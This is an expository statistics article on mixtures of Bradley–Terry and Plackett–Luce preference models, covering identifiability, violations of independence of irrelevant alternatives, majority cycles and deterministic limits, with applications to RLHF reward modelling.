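# Mixtures of Bradley–Terry Models of Human Preferences: Deterministic Limits, Identifiability and Strength of Preference

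## What is the Bradley–Terry model?

The Bradley–Terry model is a probability model for choices between two options. It assigns each option a number, and the two numbers determine how often a person chooses one over the other. Statisticians mostly use it to estimate these numbers from the results of pairwise comparisons. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, list uses in chess, wine tasting, journal citations, animal behaviour and the development of large language models. In chess, the numbers stand for playing strength. When the options are things a person might want, the numbers stand for how much that person values each one.

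The model suits people whose choices are not perfectly consistent. Someone who likes tea slightly more than coffee will choose tea on most mornings and coffee on some, and the stronger their preference for tea, the more often they will choose it. The basic model describes one person choosing repeatedly between the same options, so it must be extended to describe a population whose members disagree.

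### Two ways to write the formula

The older version uses positive weights. If option x has weight c_x and option y has weight c_y, then

P(x over y) = c_x / (c_x + c_y).

An option of weight 3 therefore beats an option of weight 1 three times in four.

The other version uses utilities. A utility u(x) is a number, positive or negative, for how much the person values x, and a utility gap is the difference between two such numbers for the same person. A second quantity, the inverse temperature β, measures how sharply choices follow utility gaps. With these,

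P(x over y) = σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at t = 0. The name "inverse temperature" comes from physics, where heat means random motion, so a large β means little noise. (Some papers call β itself the temperature, which gets the direction backwards.)

The two versions are the same model. Set c_x = e^(βu(x)) for every option, and the weight formula becomes

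e^(βu(x)) / (e^(βu(x)) + e^(βu(y))).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by e^(βu(x)) gives 1/(1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))), which is the utility formula. Taking the logarithm of a weight and dividing by β recovers the utility. Bradley and Terry recommended using the logarithms to discuss differences between options because the logarithms, unlike the raw weights, lie on a linear scale. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* reproduces the passage in which they say this.

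Take one pair, with a utility gap of 0.5 in favour of x:

| β | β × gap | Odds for x | P(x over y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 12 to 1 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 5 | 148 to 1 | 0.99 |

The person's tastes are the same in every row. Only the noise changes, and this moves the choice from close to a coin toss to nearly certain. At β = 0 the choice is exactly a coin toss, whatever the utilities.

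The model's structure is easier to see in the odds column than in the probabilities. The odds for x over y are c_x/c_y, so their logarithm is β times the utility gap, and odds multiply along a chain. If a person chooses tea over coffee at 2 to 1 and coffee over milk at 3 to 1, then under the model they must choose tea over milk at 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. Hamilton and colleagues recount that I. J. Good derived the whole model from this multiplication rule in 1955.

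That is a strong restriction. Ten options make 45 pairs, and in principle a person could have any probability of choosing one option over the other in each pair, but a Bradley–Terry model has only nine free numbers to set all 45 probabilities. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives rock–paper–scissors as a simple case where the model fails. Similarly, a person who usually chooses tea over coffee, coffee over milk and milk over tea does not fit the model, whatever the utilities. Enough repeated choices will show that the model is wrong about that person.

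### Where the logistic curve comes from

The usual justification for a logistic curve, rather than some other S-shaped curve, is a random utility model. In this model, a person always picks the option that looks best at that moment, but how good each option looks varies from moment to moment. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that the same person may give different answers when shown the same pair twice. He concluded that the impression made by an item, such as a specimen of handwriting, fluctuates around a typical value.

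In symbols, the momentary value of x is V(x) = u(x) + ε_x, where ε_x is a fresh random error, and the person chooses x over y when V(x) exceeds V(y). To get the Bradley–Terry model, suppose that the errors are independent and that each follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail:

P(ε ≤ t) = exp(−e^(−βt)).

β controls the spread of the noise. Course notes from the Swiss university EPFL give the variance as π²/(6β²), so the standard deviation is about 1.28 at β = 1 and about 0.13 at β = 10. If two options differ in utility by 0.5, the noise often reverses their order at β = 1 but almost never at β = 10.

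The derivation takes three steps. Adding u(x) to the error shifts its distribution, and with c_x = e^(βu(x)) the result is

P(V(x) ≤ t) = exp(−c_x e^(−βt)).

Next, suppose V(x) lands at some value t. Then x wins if V(y) lands below t. Multiplying the density of V(x) at t by the probability that V(y) is below t, and adding up over all t, gives

P(x over y) = ∫ exp(−c_y e^(−βt)) · βc_x e^(−βt) exp(−c_x e^(−βt)) dt.

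The integral looks worse than it is. Substitute s = e^(−βt), and it collapses to

c_x ∫₀^∞ e^(−(c_x + c_y)s) ds = c_x / (c_x + c_y),

which is the weight formula.

Thurstone used normal errors instead of Gumbel errors. Hamilton and colleagues report Thompson and Singh's 1967 explanation of how each distribution could arise. Suppose a sensation comes from a very large number of small stimuli. If the mind averages them, the sensation is approximately normal, which gives Thurstone's model. If the mind responds to the strongest one, the sensation tends, for many common kinds of stimulus, towards a Gumbel distribution, which gives the Bradley–Terry model. In practice the two fitted models are usually very similar, so fit is rarely the reason to choose one over the other.

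Gumbel errors are sufficient to produce the logistic curve for pairwise choices but not necessary, so we can infer little about psychology from the curve. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that other error distributions, though odd ones, give exactly the same probabilities for every pair. Pairwise choices alone therefore can't distinguish them from Gumbel errors. If the data also include choices from sets of three, the Gumbel distribution is the only one that works among models with independent, identically distributed errors.

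### Full rankings: the Plackett–Luce model

People often rank several options instead of choosing between two. The Plackett–Luce model extends the same weights to that case by building the ranking from the top. The person chooses a favourite from the whole set, with probability proportional to weight, then a favourite from what remains, and so on down. The probability of the ranking x₁ ≻ x₂ ≻ … ≻ xₙ (where ≻ means "ranks above") is the product

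∏ⱼ e^(βu(xⱼ)) / (e^(βu(xⱼ)) + e^(βu(xⱼ₊₁)) + … + e^(βu(xₙ))),

with j running from 1 to n − 1, since the last place fills itself.

If tea has weight 3, coffee weight 2 and milk weight 1, the Plackett–Luce model puts tea first with probability 3/6 and then coffee above milk with probability 2/3, so the ranking tea, coffee, milk has probability 1/3. The three rankings that place tea above coffee have a total probability of 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/10 = 3/5, which equals the Bradley–Terry probability 3/(3 + 2) that tea beats coffee. The two models agree on every pair because the same Gumbel draws generate both. When V is drawn once for every option, sorting the options from highest to lowest V gives a Plackett–Luce ranking, and comparing the V of any two options gives a Bradley–Terry choice.

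Both models rest on a principle that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959, now called Luce's choice axiom. It requires the relative odds of choosing two options to stay the same whatever else is on offer. For example, if the odds of choosing tea over coffee are 3 to 2, they remain 3 to 2 when milk is also offered.

The axiom has a well-known counterexample. Suppose a commuter takes the car half the time and a red bus half the time, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. The three vehicles have equal weights, so the model predicts that the commuter will now drive only a third of the time. This prediction is implausible because the model assumes independent errors, when whatever makes the red bus attractive on a given morning makes the blue one attractive too.

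Yellott found a weaker requirement that is harder to object to. If a person can choose among one cup of coffee, one cup of tea and one glass of milk, replacing each drink with k identical copies should not change the total probability of choosing coffee. Unlike in the bus example, every option is duplicated equally. In a random utility model with independent, identically distributed errors, this requirement alone implies that the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, and Luce's axiom follows. Anyone who rejects the axiom because of the bus example must therefore also give up another assumption, most naturally the independence of the errors.

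### What choices leave free

Adding 100 to all of a person's utilities doesn't change the differences between them, so it doesn't change any choice probability. In the weight version, doubling all the weights has no effect either, because their ratios stay the same. The zero point of utility is therefore a convention. Analysts usually set one option's utility to zero or make the utilities sum to zero.

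The scale of the utilities is arbitrary in the same way. The formula contains β and the utilities only as a product, so a gap of 0.5 with β = 10 and a gap of 5 with β = 1 both give a probability of 0.99, and choices cannot distinguish them. This is because, in the random utility picture, multiplying every momentary value, errors included, by the same positive number leaves the same option on top, as noted in slides from EPFL. Choices do determine the size of a gap relative to the noise, which is why choice frequencies carry some information about strength of preference.

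The common fix is to set β to 1 and let the utilities absorb it. Bierlaire warns in *Derivation of the logit model* that a scale may still exist even if the data cannot determine it, and that it matters when applying a fitted model to a new setting. If people choose more carefully there, the utility gaps will be larger relative to the noise even though nobody's tastes have changed. Both freedoms also apply to each person separately. Two people can make identical choices even if one cares ten times as much about the outcome and is ten times as noisy, so comparing utilities between people requires an assumption from outside the choice data.

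This is a failure of identifiability. A model's parameters are identifiable when different settings always produce different probabilities for the data, so that unlimited data of that kind would determine them uniquely. The utilities of a Bradley–Terry model are not identifiable as they stand, since u and u + 100 produce the same probabilities. Setting β to 1 and the utility of tea to 0 makes them identifiable, provided that the comparisons connect all the options, as Fang and colleagues point out. If a person only compares tea with coffee and apples with pears, the choices determine the utility gap within each pair but not the gap between the drinks and the fruit.

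The definition includes the words "of a given kind" because one kind of data may determine a quantity that another kind can't. In Yellott's result, for example, choices from pairs don't determine the error distribution, but choices from pairs and triples together do. The word "unlimited" excludes problems caused by too little data. If tea happens to win all twenty of its comparisons, its best-fitting utility is infinite, but more mornings of data will probably fix that, whereas no number of mornings will determine β.

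A weaker standard is generic identifiability, which requires uniqueness everywhere except on a set of parameter values of measure zero. Parameters picked at random would almost surely fall outside that set. The distinction hardly comes up for one person, but it becomes important once a population contains several types of people.

### Origins and present use

Several people arrived at the model separately. Thurstone's 1927 paper supplied the idea of random utility, with normal errors. The formula first appeared in a paper on chess tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, usually dated 1929, though Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928* gives the earlier year. Zermelo wanted fair ratings for tournaments in which some players had met more often than others, and fixed the scale of the weights, which the model leaves free, by making them sum to a constant. The paper had little influence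 for about 25 years. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same model in 1952 without citing Zermelo, and it is now named after them. Luce's 1959 axiom then gave the formula a foundation in the theory of choice, and Luce also noticed that for pairs its predictions were almost the same as Thurstone's. Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley showed that Thurstone's model becomes Luce's when the errors follow a Gumbel distribution.

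Thurstone had already recognised that using judgements from a group rather than one observer required an extra assumption. He thought this assumption was safe provided the group was "not split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements."

Developers of language models now take that step routinely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare two responses to the same prompt. Developers usually fit one Bradley–Terry model to all the annotators' choices, then train the language model towards responses with high fitted utility. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observe that fitting a single model treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a single shared judgement.

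## How does a mixture describe a population that disagrees?

A mixture drops the assumption that people are interchangeable and gives each person their own utilities. A distribution D describes how common each set of utilities is in the population. A person picked at random has utilities u drawn from D, and chooses between x and y by the Bradley–Terry formula with that u. The pooled win rate, meaning the share of the whole population's choices between x and y that go to x, is the average of these individual probabilities:

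p(x ≻ y) = E_{u∼D}[σ(β(u(x) − u(y)))].

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use this definition in *Distortion of AI Alignment* to study how well language-model training serves users who want different things.

Suppose half of a population likes tea best, then coffee, then milk, with βu equal to 4, 2 and 0. The other half is indifferent, with βu equal to 0 for all three drinks. People in the first half choose tea over coffee with probability σ(2) = 0.88 and people in the second half with probability 0.5, so tea's pooled win rate over coffee is 0.69, although nobody in the population chooses tea over coffee at that rate.

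The formula has a single β for everyone, but it can still represent people whose choices differ in how noisy they are, because smaller utilities produce the same choices as more noise. Adding up utilities across people therefore treats someone who chooses noisily as someone who cares little. Gölz and colleagues put people on a common scale by assuming a common β and utilities between 0 and 1.

### Types and continuous spreads

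The simplest mixtures have finitely many types, each a group of people with the same utilities. If type h makes up a share w_h of the population and has utilities u_h, the average becomes a sum:

p(x ≻ y) = Σ_h w_h σ(β(u_h(x) − u_h(y))).

The tea example has two types, each making up half of the population. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) suggests film ratings as a case where types are plausible, since adults and children may want different things.

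Tastes can also vary by degrees. Suppose the gap β(u(x) − u(y)) is normally distributed across people with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. Someone with the average gap chooses x 88% of the time, but the pooled win rate is only about 78%. The logistic curve flattens out near 1, so people with unusually large gaps raise the average only a little, while people with small or negative gaps lower it a lot. Such an average usually has no closed formula, so analysts approximate it by drawing many sets of utilities from D, computing the choice probability for each and taking the mean.

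Economists have used these models since 1980 and call them mixed logit. "Logit" is their word for the rule that people choose each available option with probability proportional to e^(βu). McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, credit the idea to two 1980 papers, one by Boyd and Mellman and the other by Cardell and Dunbar. Both papers modelled demand for cars, using market shares instead of individual purchases. When D has finitely many types, economists call the mixture a latent class model, "latent" because the analyst doesn't see which class a person belongs to.

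Much applied work also assumes that a person's utility for a car is a weighted sum of the car's attributes, such as price and range, and that only the weights differ between people. This restriction leaves far less to estimate and lets an analyst predict demand for a car not yet on the market. Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit*, reserve the name "random coefficients logit" for this restricted version, though they note that economists often use the two names interchangeably.

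A small number of types in a fitted model may just be a convenient approximation to a continuous spread of preferences. McFadden and Train cite simulation studies in which models with only a few classes captured quite complex patterns of variation. In most cases, then, a fitted model with four types is not evidence that the population contains four kinds of people.

### Why the average is not a Bradley–Terry model

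In a single Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons, so log-odds add. This rule holds within each half of the tea-drinking population but not for the population as a whole.

| | Tea over coffee | Coffee over milk | Tea over milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen half | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Indifferent half | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Whole population | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Single model matching the first two columns | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

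A pooled win rate of 0.69 means odds of 2.23 to 1. Under a single Bradley–Terry model, the odds from the two comparisons linking tea to milk multiply, giving odds of 4.97 to 1 for tea over milk, or a win rate of 0.83. The mixture gives odds of 2.86 to 1, or a win rate of 0.74.

The shortfall comes from the indifferent half, whose members choose milk half the time however much the keen half prefers tea, so the pooled rate can never exceed 0.75. A longer chain makes the discrepancy worse. If we add water, which the keen half likes 2 units less than milk, a single model predicts that tea beats water 92% of the time, while the mixture still gives 75%.

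A single model can also err in the other direction. Suppose half the population has βu of (4, 0, 0) for tea, coffee and milk, and the other half has (4, 4, 0). The pooled rates for tea over coffee and for coffee over milk are both 0.74, from which a single model predicts 0.89 for tea over milk. The true rate is 0.98, because everyone strongly prefers tea to milk and disagrees only about where coffee belongs. Other mixtures depart further from a single model and produce majority cycles, in which most choices favour tea over coffee, coffee over milk and milk over tea.

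A single Bradley–Terry model can sometimes fit the pooled comparisons of a population that disagrees. If half the population has βu of (4, 2, 0) and the other half has (0, 2, 4), every pooled win rate is 0.5. A model with equal utilities fits these rates perfectly, although nobody in the population is indifferent. A good fit to pooled comparisons is therefore weak evidence that people agree.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

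Under Luce's choice axiom, known in economics as independence of irrelevant alternatives, the relative odds of choosing two options stay the same whatever else is available. Each type in a mixture satisfies the axiom, but the population generally doesn't. In the example with keen and indifferent halves, the population chooses tea over coffee at odds of 2.23 to 1 when those are the only options. When milk is also available, 60% choose tea, 23% coffee and 17% milk, so the odds of tea to coffee rise to 2.66 to 1. This happens because nearly everyone who switches to milk comes from the indifferent half, and indifferent people made up most of coffee's support but a minority of tea's.

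The population with exactly opposed halves violates the property more strongly. All three drinks tie in every pair, so under independence each would get a third of the choices when people pick from all three. Instead, tea and milk get 44% each, and coffee, which is nobody's favourite, gets 12%.

Violations like these are often an advantage, because independence makes poor predictions about near-duplicates such as the red and blue buses. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of three messages that guess a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Adding "feline" should not reduce how often people choose "dog". In a population of dog lovers and cat lovers it doesn't, because the dog lovers still choose "dog" and the cat lovers split between "cat" and "feline".

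Brownstone and Train (1999), in *Forecasting new product penetration with flexible substitution patterns*, describe a commercial version of the problem. Among households with the same observed characteristics, a single logit model predicts that a new electric car will take the same proportion of buyers from large luxury cars as from small petrol cars. But a small electric car should mostly attract people who already like small cars, which a mixture can represent. They applied such mixtures to a Californian survey about petrol, electric, methanol and natural-gas vehicles.

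Assuming independence can reverse a ranking. Xu and colleagues fitted a reward model, which assigns each response a score, to choices among four answers to a question, of which one was a concise answer from the language model GPT-3.5 and three were more informative answers from GPT-4. The reward model scored the GPT-3.5 answers higher even when a large majority of annotators preferred GPT-4's. This happens because the informative answers split the vote. Suppose 70% of annotators like informative answers and choose evenly among the three, while the other 30% choose the concise one. Each informative answer then gets only 23% of the choices. Under independence, these shares imply that the concise answer would win 56% of head-to-head comparisons with any one informative answer, when it would really win 30%.

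A violation of independence doesn't prove that the population is mixed, however. Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models*, asked people online which of several foods was most similar to a target food. They found clear violations, both with questions designed to provoke them and with random questions. A mixture could have been the cause, so they also tested whether the respondents differed from one another. The responses were consistent with a homogeneous population, and they concluded that the other foods on offer changed how people judged similarity. If so, each person violates independence, and no mixture of Bradley–Terry or logit models describes them correctly.

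### When can one model represent the comparisons?

The exact condition appears in a paper by Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* They make no assumption about the people behind the data and start from the comparisons themselves. Let P(x, y) be the share of recorded comparisons in which x beats y. One Bradley–Terry model can represent the win rates if and only if there is a positive number h(x) for each option such that

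P(x, y) / P(y, x) = h(x) / h(y)

for every pair that anyone compares. In language-model data, the options are responses to a prompt, and each prompt has its own set of numbers h.

The numbers h are the weights in the older version of the formula, so the condition requires the observed odds to be ratios of these weights.

The keen and indifferent halves, pooled together, fail this test. The first two pooled rates imply that h(tea)/h(coffee) and h(coffee)/h(milk) are each 2.23, so h(tea)/h(milk) should be 4.97, but the observed odds are 2.86. If people had compared only tea with coffee and coffee with milk, a single model would have fitted perfectly and wrongly predicted a rate of 0.83 for tea over milk. In general, the test can fail only when the compared pairs form a loop.

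Pukdee and colleagues also connect the condition to how a dataset is made. If the winner of each comparison is drawn from a distribution p₊ and the loser is drawn independently from p₋, a Bradley–Terry model always represents the win rates, with βu(x) = log(p₊(x)/p₋(x)). A developer can arrange this by using one generator for good responses and another for bad ones. The fitted utilities then describe the two generators and need not reflect anyone's preferences.

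The converse is weaker. If a Bradley–Terry model represents the win rates, some dataset with independent winners and losers has the same win rates, but winners and losers in the actual dataset may still be dependent. They must be dependent when every comparison involves two different options and some option both wins and loses, even if all the choices come from one person who follows the model exactly. Dependence is therefore at most a warning sign that the model may be wrong. Pukdee and colleagues say the model may well be wrong for datasets where someone makes the winning response by editing the losing one.

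When the condition fails, more data does not make up for it. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues trained a single model on comparisons that satisfied the condition and on comparisons that violated it. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to about 131,000, the average error in the predicted win rates fell from 0.069 to 0.028 when the condition held, but only from 0.102 to 0.066 when it did not. The single model still produces a set of utilities when the condition fails, but which option they favour is a separate question.

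### Three kinds of data

What we can learn about D depends on whether the data link choices made by the same person. Anonymous comparisons are single choices without this link, so even an unlimited number of them determines only the pooled win rate of each pair. Zhang and colleagues point out that if tea beats coffee in one record and milk beats water in another, the two choices may come from people of different types.

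Several comparisons per person carry more information because each person's utilities are the same in all of them. The probability of a series of choices is found by multiplying the probabilities within each person, then averaging over people. In the tea example, a random person chooses tea over coffee twice with probability (0.88² + 0.5²)/2 = 0.51, while two randomly chosen people both choose tea with probability 0.69² = 0.48. The gap is due entirely to differences between people, and it can't be detected in anonymous data.

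This calculation assumes that the noise is drawn independently for each answer. Gölz and colleagues don't require this. They allow for a user who forms one ranking and answers every question from it. Such a user always gives the same answer to a repeated question, so asking twice adds no information. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) assumes independent noise, and its results depend on learning from repeated questions. Someone who remembers their previous answer will probably violate the independence assumption.

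Repeated comparisons are also hard to collect. Aiyer and Shao cite a dataset from LM Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. The dataset has 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Even those votes may not count as repetitions, since a person who wants a concise answer to one question may want a detailed answer to another. Aiyer and Shao therefore treat each combination of a user and a task as having its own utilities.

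The third kind of data is full rankings, where each person orders all the options. The corresponding model is a mixture of Plackett–Luce models, which averages each type's probability for the whole ranking. The keen half produces the ranking tea, coffee, milk with probability 0.76 and the indifferent half with probability 1/6, so the population produces it 47% of the time. A ranking links all of a person's pairwise choices, but it contains only one draw of their noise. If an indifferent person made the three comparisons separately, with fresh noise each time, they would contradict themselves a quarter of the time by choosing in a circle, which a ranking can never show. Still, an analyst with unlimited rankings can calculate every pooled win rate by counting how often one option appears above another, whereas the pooled win rates do not in general determine how common each ranking is.

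## What happens as each person's choices become deterministic?

As β grows, each person's choices become less noisy, and in the limit everyone always chooses the option they value more. A mixture of Bradley–Terry models then becomes a distribution over fixed orderings, which is how voting theory usually describes a population.

### One person

A person chooses x over y with probability σ(βd) = 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d = u(x) − u(y) is their utility gap between x and y. If d is positive, the probability tends to 1 as β grows, because e^(−βd) shrinks to 0. If d is negative, the probability tends to 0, because e^(−βd) grows without bound. If d is 0, the probability is one half at every β.

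The error is easy to bound. When d is positive, the person chooses the option they value less with probability

1 − σ(βd) = 1/(1 + e^(βd)) < e^(−βd),

and the case of negative d is the mirror image, so the error is at most e^(−β|d|).

The result for rankings follows from the result for pairs. Suppose the person's true ordering is x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, with no ties. A ranking matches it exactly when x₁ is above x₂, x₂ is above x₃, and so on through the n − 1 neighbouring pairs. A Plackett–Luce ranking reverses any given pair exactly as often as a Bradley–Terry choice would. The probability of at least one reversal is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities, so

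P(ranking differs from the true ordering) ≤ (n − 1) e^(−βδ),

where δ is the smallest gap between neighbours. If some options tie, the model puts them in random order among themselves, with every order equally likely, and in the limit everything else falls into its correct place.

Whether a given β is large depends on the gaps between utilities. With three options at utilities 1, 0.5 and 0, β = 10 produces the true ordering 98.7% of the time. With eleven options evenly spaced between 0 and 1, the same β produces the true ordering about 1.3% of the time, because neighbours are 0.1 apart and each neighbouring pair is reversed 27% of the time.

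### The whole population

For a population, the gap d varies from person to person and the pooled win rate is the average E[σ(βd)]. Each person's probability tends to 1, ½ or 0, which suggests that

p(x ≻ y) → P(d > 0) + ½ P(d = 0).

In words, the pooled win rate tends to the share of people who value x more, plus half of those who are indifferent.

Nobody contributes more than 1 to the average, so the dominated convergence theorem, a standard result about integrals, lets us take the limit person by person. Without such a bound, the limit of an average can differ from the average of the limits, for example when a shrinking group of people contributes ever larger amounts.

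There is also a direct argument. Pick a small number ε. People whose gaps are between 0 and ε in size choose the wrong option at most half the time, and people with larger gaps do so with probability at most e^(−βε). The pooled win rate is therefore within

½ P(0 < |d| < ε) + e^(−βε)

of its limit. We can make the first term as small as we like by choosing ε small enough, and then the second by making β large enough.

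The same reasoning shows that the probability of each ranking tends to the share of people who hold it, where a person with ties counts as an equal fraction of a person for each ranking compatible with their utilities. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (Chang, Narita and Saito, 2026) uses dominated convergence to prove the corresponding limit for choices from larger sets. The proof doesn't require Gumbel errors, and normal errors lead to the same limit.

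In the limit, each choice depends only on the sign of the utility gap, so it no longer shows whether the person cares a lot or hardly at all. Partly for this reason, guarantees about average utility get worse as β rises. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) note in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that the best achievable distortion grows like β/2, where distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average utility to the average utility a method achieves.

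### Near-ties make convergence slow

One person's error shrinks exponentially in β, but a population's usually doesn't. The reason is the people who are nearly indifferent.

Suppose the gap has a continuous density f across the population, with f(0) > 0. Someone with gap t chooses the option they value less with probability 1/(1 + e^(β|t|)), so the overall share of misordered choices is

∫ f(t) / (1 + e^(β|t|)) dt = (1/β) ∫ f(s/β) / (1 + e^|s|) ds,

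where the second form comes from substituting s = βt. As β grows, f(s/β) tends to f(0). What remains is the integral of 1/(1 + e^|s|) over the whole line, which equals 2 ln 2. For large β, then, the share of misordered choices is about

2 ln 2 · f(0) / β.

At any β, people with gaps much smaller than 1/β still choose almost at random. Doubling β roughly halves their number but never brings it to zero.

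The table compares two populations in which the average size of the gap is 0.5.

| β | Misordered choices if every gap is 0.5 | Misordered choices if gaps are spread evenly from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 38% |
| 5 | 7.6% | 13.7% |
| 10 | 0.67% | 6.9% |
| 20 | 0.0045% | 3.5% |

The two populations are indistinguishable by this measure at β = 1, but at β = 20 the second makes several hundred times as many misordered choices as the first.

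Pooled win rates converge faster than this, because mistakes in favour of x offset mistakes in favour of y. In the evenly spread population they cancel completely, and the pooled rate is one half at every β. More generally, the remaining error comes from the difference between f(t) and f(−t), which near zero is about 2f′(0)t, where f′(0) is the slope of the density at zero. Multiplying this difference by the error probability and integrating over positive t gives a pooled win rate that differs from its limit by about π²f′(0)/(6β²), which is of order 1/β² instead of 1/β.

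In the earlier normal example, gaps have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the pooled win rate is about 78% at β = 2. As β grows, the rate approaches 84.1%, the share of people who value x more. At β = 10 it is already 83.7%, although people still pick the option they value less in 3.4% of choices. A pooled rate that has nearly stopped changing is therefore poor evidence that individuals have stopped choosing at random.

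Near-ties also mean that no single β is large enough to approximate the deterministic limit for every pair of options. In the limit, two identical jobs would split their applicants equally, but one extra cent of pay at either job would attract everyone who cares about pay. Sandomirskiy and colleagues exclude such jumps from their characterisation of random coefficients logit by requiring that very small changes in outcomes have only very small effects on choice probabilities. Every model with finite β and linear utilities meets this requirement, but the deterministic limit does not.

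### A majority cycle with equal average utilities

Suppose a population consists of three equal groups, whose utilities for options a, b and c are rotations of the same three numbers.

| | a | b | c | Ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | a, b, c |
| Group 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | b, c, a |
| Group 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | c, a, b |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer a to b by 0.5, and group 2 prefers b to a by 1. The pooled win rate is therefore

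p(a ≻ b) = ⅔ σ(β/2) + ⅓ σ(−β),

which is 0.505 at β = 1, 0.618 at β = 5 and 0.662 at β = 10. Since the groups are rotations of each other, p(b ≻ c) and p(c ≻ a) have the same values.

In the limit, all three rates are 2/3, which gives the majority cycle that Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Each person ranks the options consistently, and the cycle appears only in their pooled choices. Average utility is the same for all three options, so it cannot explain the cycle.

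Noise weakens the cycle but does not remove it. At every positive β, two people with gaps of 0.5 move the pooled rate further than one person with an opposing gap of 1, because the logistic curve bends downwards for positive gaps. When β is small, the relevant part of the curve is almost straight, so the opposing gaps nearly cancel and p(a ≻ b) exceeds one half by only about β³/192. An analyst would then need an enormous sample to detect the cycle.

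### Every distribution over orderings is a limit

The deterministic limit of a mixture is always a distribution over orderings, and every such distribution is the limit of some mixture of Plackett–Luce models.

To prove this, take a target distribution over the orderings of n options and create one type for each ordering that has positive probability. Give the type utilities n − 1, n − 2, …, 0, from the top of its ordering to the bottom, and make its share of the population equal to the ordering's probability. Neighbouring utilities differ by 1, so by the earlier bound each type produces a ranking other than its own ordering with probability at most (n − 1)e^(−β). The mixture's probability for any set of rankings is therefore within (n − 1)e^(−β) of the target probability. For four options at β = 10, this bound is about 0.00014.

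Batorski and Swoboda (2026) state this as a theorem in *PLR*, with at most n! types. They use Plackett–Luce models to search for a good order in which to show examples to a language model. They use mixtures because a single Plackett–Luce model cannot express every pattern of good orders. With three or more options, it cannot represent some distributions even as a limit.

A population split evenly between the orderings a, b, c and c, b, a shows why. To approach it, a single model must almost never put b first, so b's weight must be tiny compared with the larger of the other two. The model must also put a and c first about equally often, so their weights must be nearly equal. But then, whenever a comes first, c almost always beats b for second place, so the model puts b last even though everyone in the population puts it in the middle.

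If every ordering has positive probability, the mixture can match the distribution exactly at a finite β. The distributions over the n! orderings form a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, with one corner for each ordering. Its interior consists of the distributions that give every ordering positive probability. A type with large β lies close to a corner but not on it. If we take one such type near every corner and vary their shares, the mixtures fill a slightly smaller simplex inside the original. As β grows, the smaller simplex expands towards the full one and eventually contains any given interior point.

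Suppose tea and coffee are the only two options, 70% of choices favour tea, and we want to reproduce this with two opposed types whose gaps satisfy β|d| = 5. Each type then chooses its favourite 99.3% of the time. The pooled rate is 70% if about 70.3% of people belong to the tea type, because the slightly larger share offsets the noise in their choices. These types can't produce a pooled rate of 99.9%, which would need a larger β, and no finite β can produce 100%.

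A finite sample cannot show that an ordering has probability exactly zero, so if each person provides one ranking, no dataset can rule out a Plackett–Luce mixture with unrestricted types. Such a mixture can usefully describe the data, but its fit is no evidence that people choose by the Plackett–Luce rule.

Chang and colleagues derive a similar result for choices from sets of options. They aim to reproduce the choice probabilities produced by any distribution over orderings. Economists also call such a distribution a random utility model, because H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak proved in 1960 that distributions over orderings and over utilities produce the same choice probabilities. When these probabilities lie in the interior of the possible range and the types can hold any ordering, a finite mixture of logit models reproduces them exactly. The mixture needs at most 1 + Σ(|D| − 1) types,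 where the sum is over the choice sets D and |D| is the number of options in D. For four options and every possible choice set, the maximum is 18 types, fewer than the 24 possible orderings.

### What pooled win rates can look like

Not every set of pooled win rates is possible. Someone with a fixed ordering has a win rate of 1 or 0 for every pair, which gives a list of ones and zeros. If everyone has a fixed ordering, the pooled win rates are the average of these lists. The possible pooled win rates are therefore all the weighted averages of the lists for the n! orderings, which form a solid with flat faces called the linear ordering polytope. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) gives its dimension as n(n − 1)/2, one for each pair, and notes that psychologists often call it the binary choice polytope.

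When choices are noisy, a population's pooled win rates lie strictly inside this polytope, because a Bradley–Terry mixture has the same pooled win rates as the corresponding Plackett–Luce mixture, which is a distribution that gives every ordering positive probability. Conversely, any point strictly inside comes from such a distribution, and we have just seen that a finite mixture reproduces it exactly. A set of pooled win rates therefore comes from some Bradley–Terry mixture if and only if it lies in the interior of the linear ordering polytope. By Carathéodory's theorem on weighted averages, n(n − 1)/2 + 1 types are always enough.

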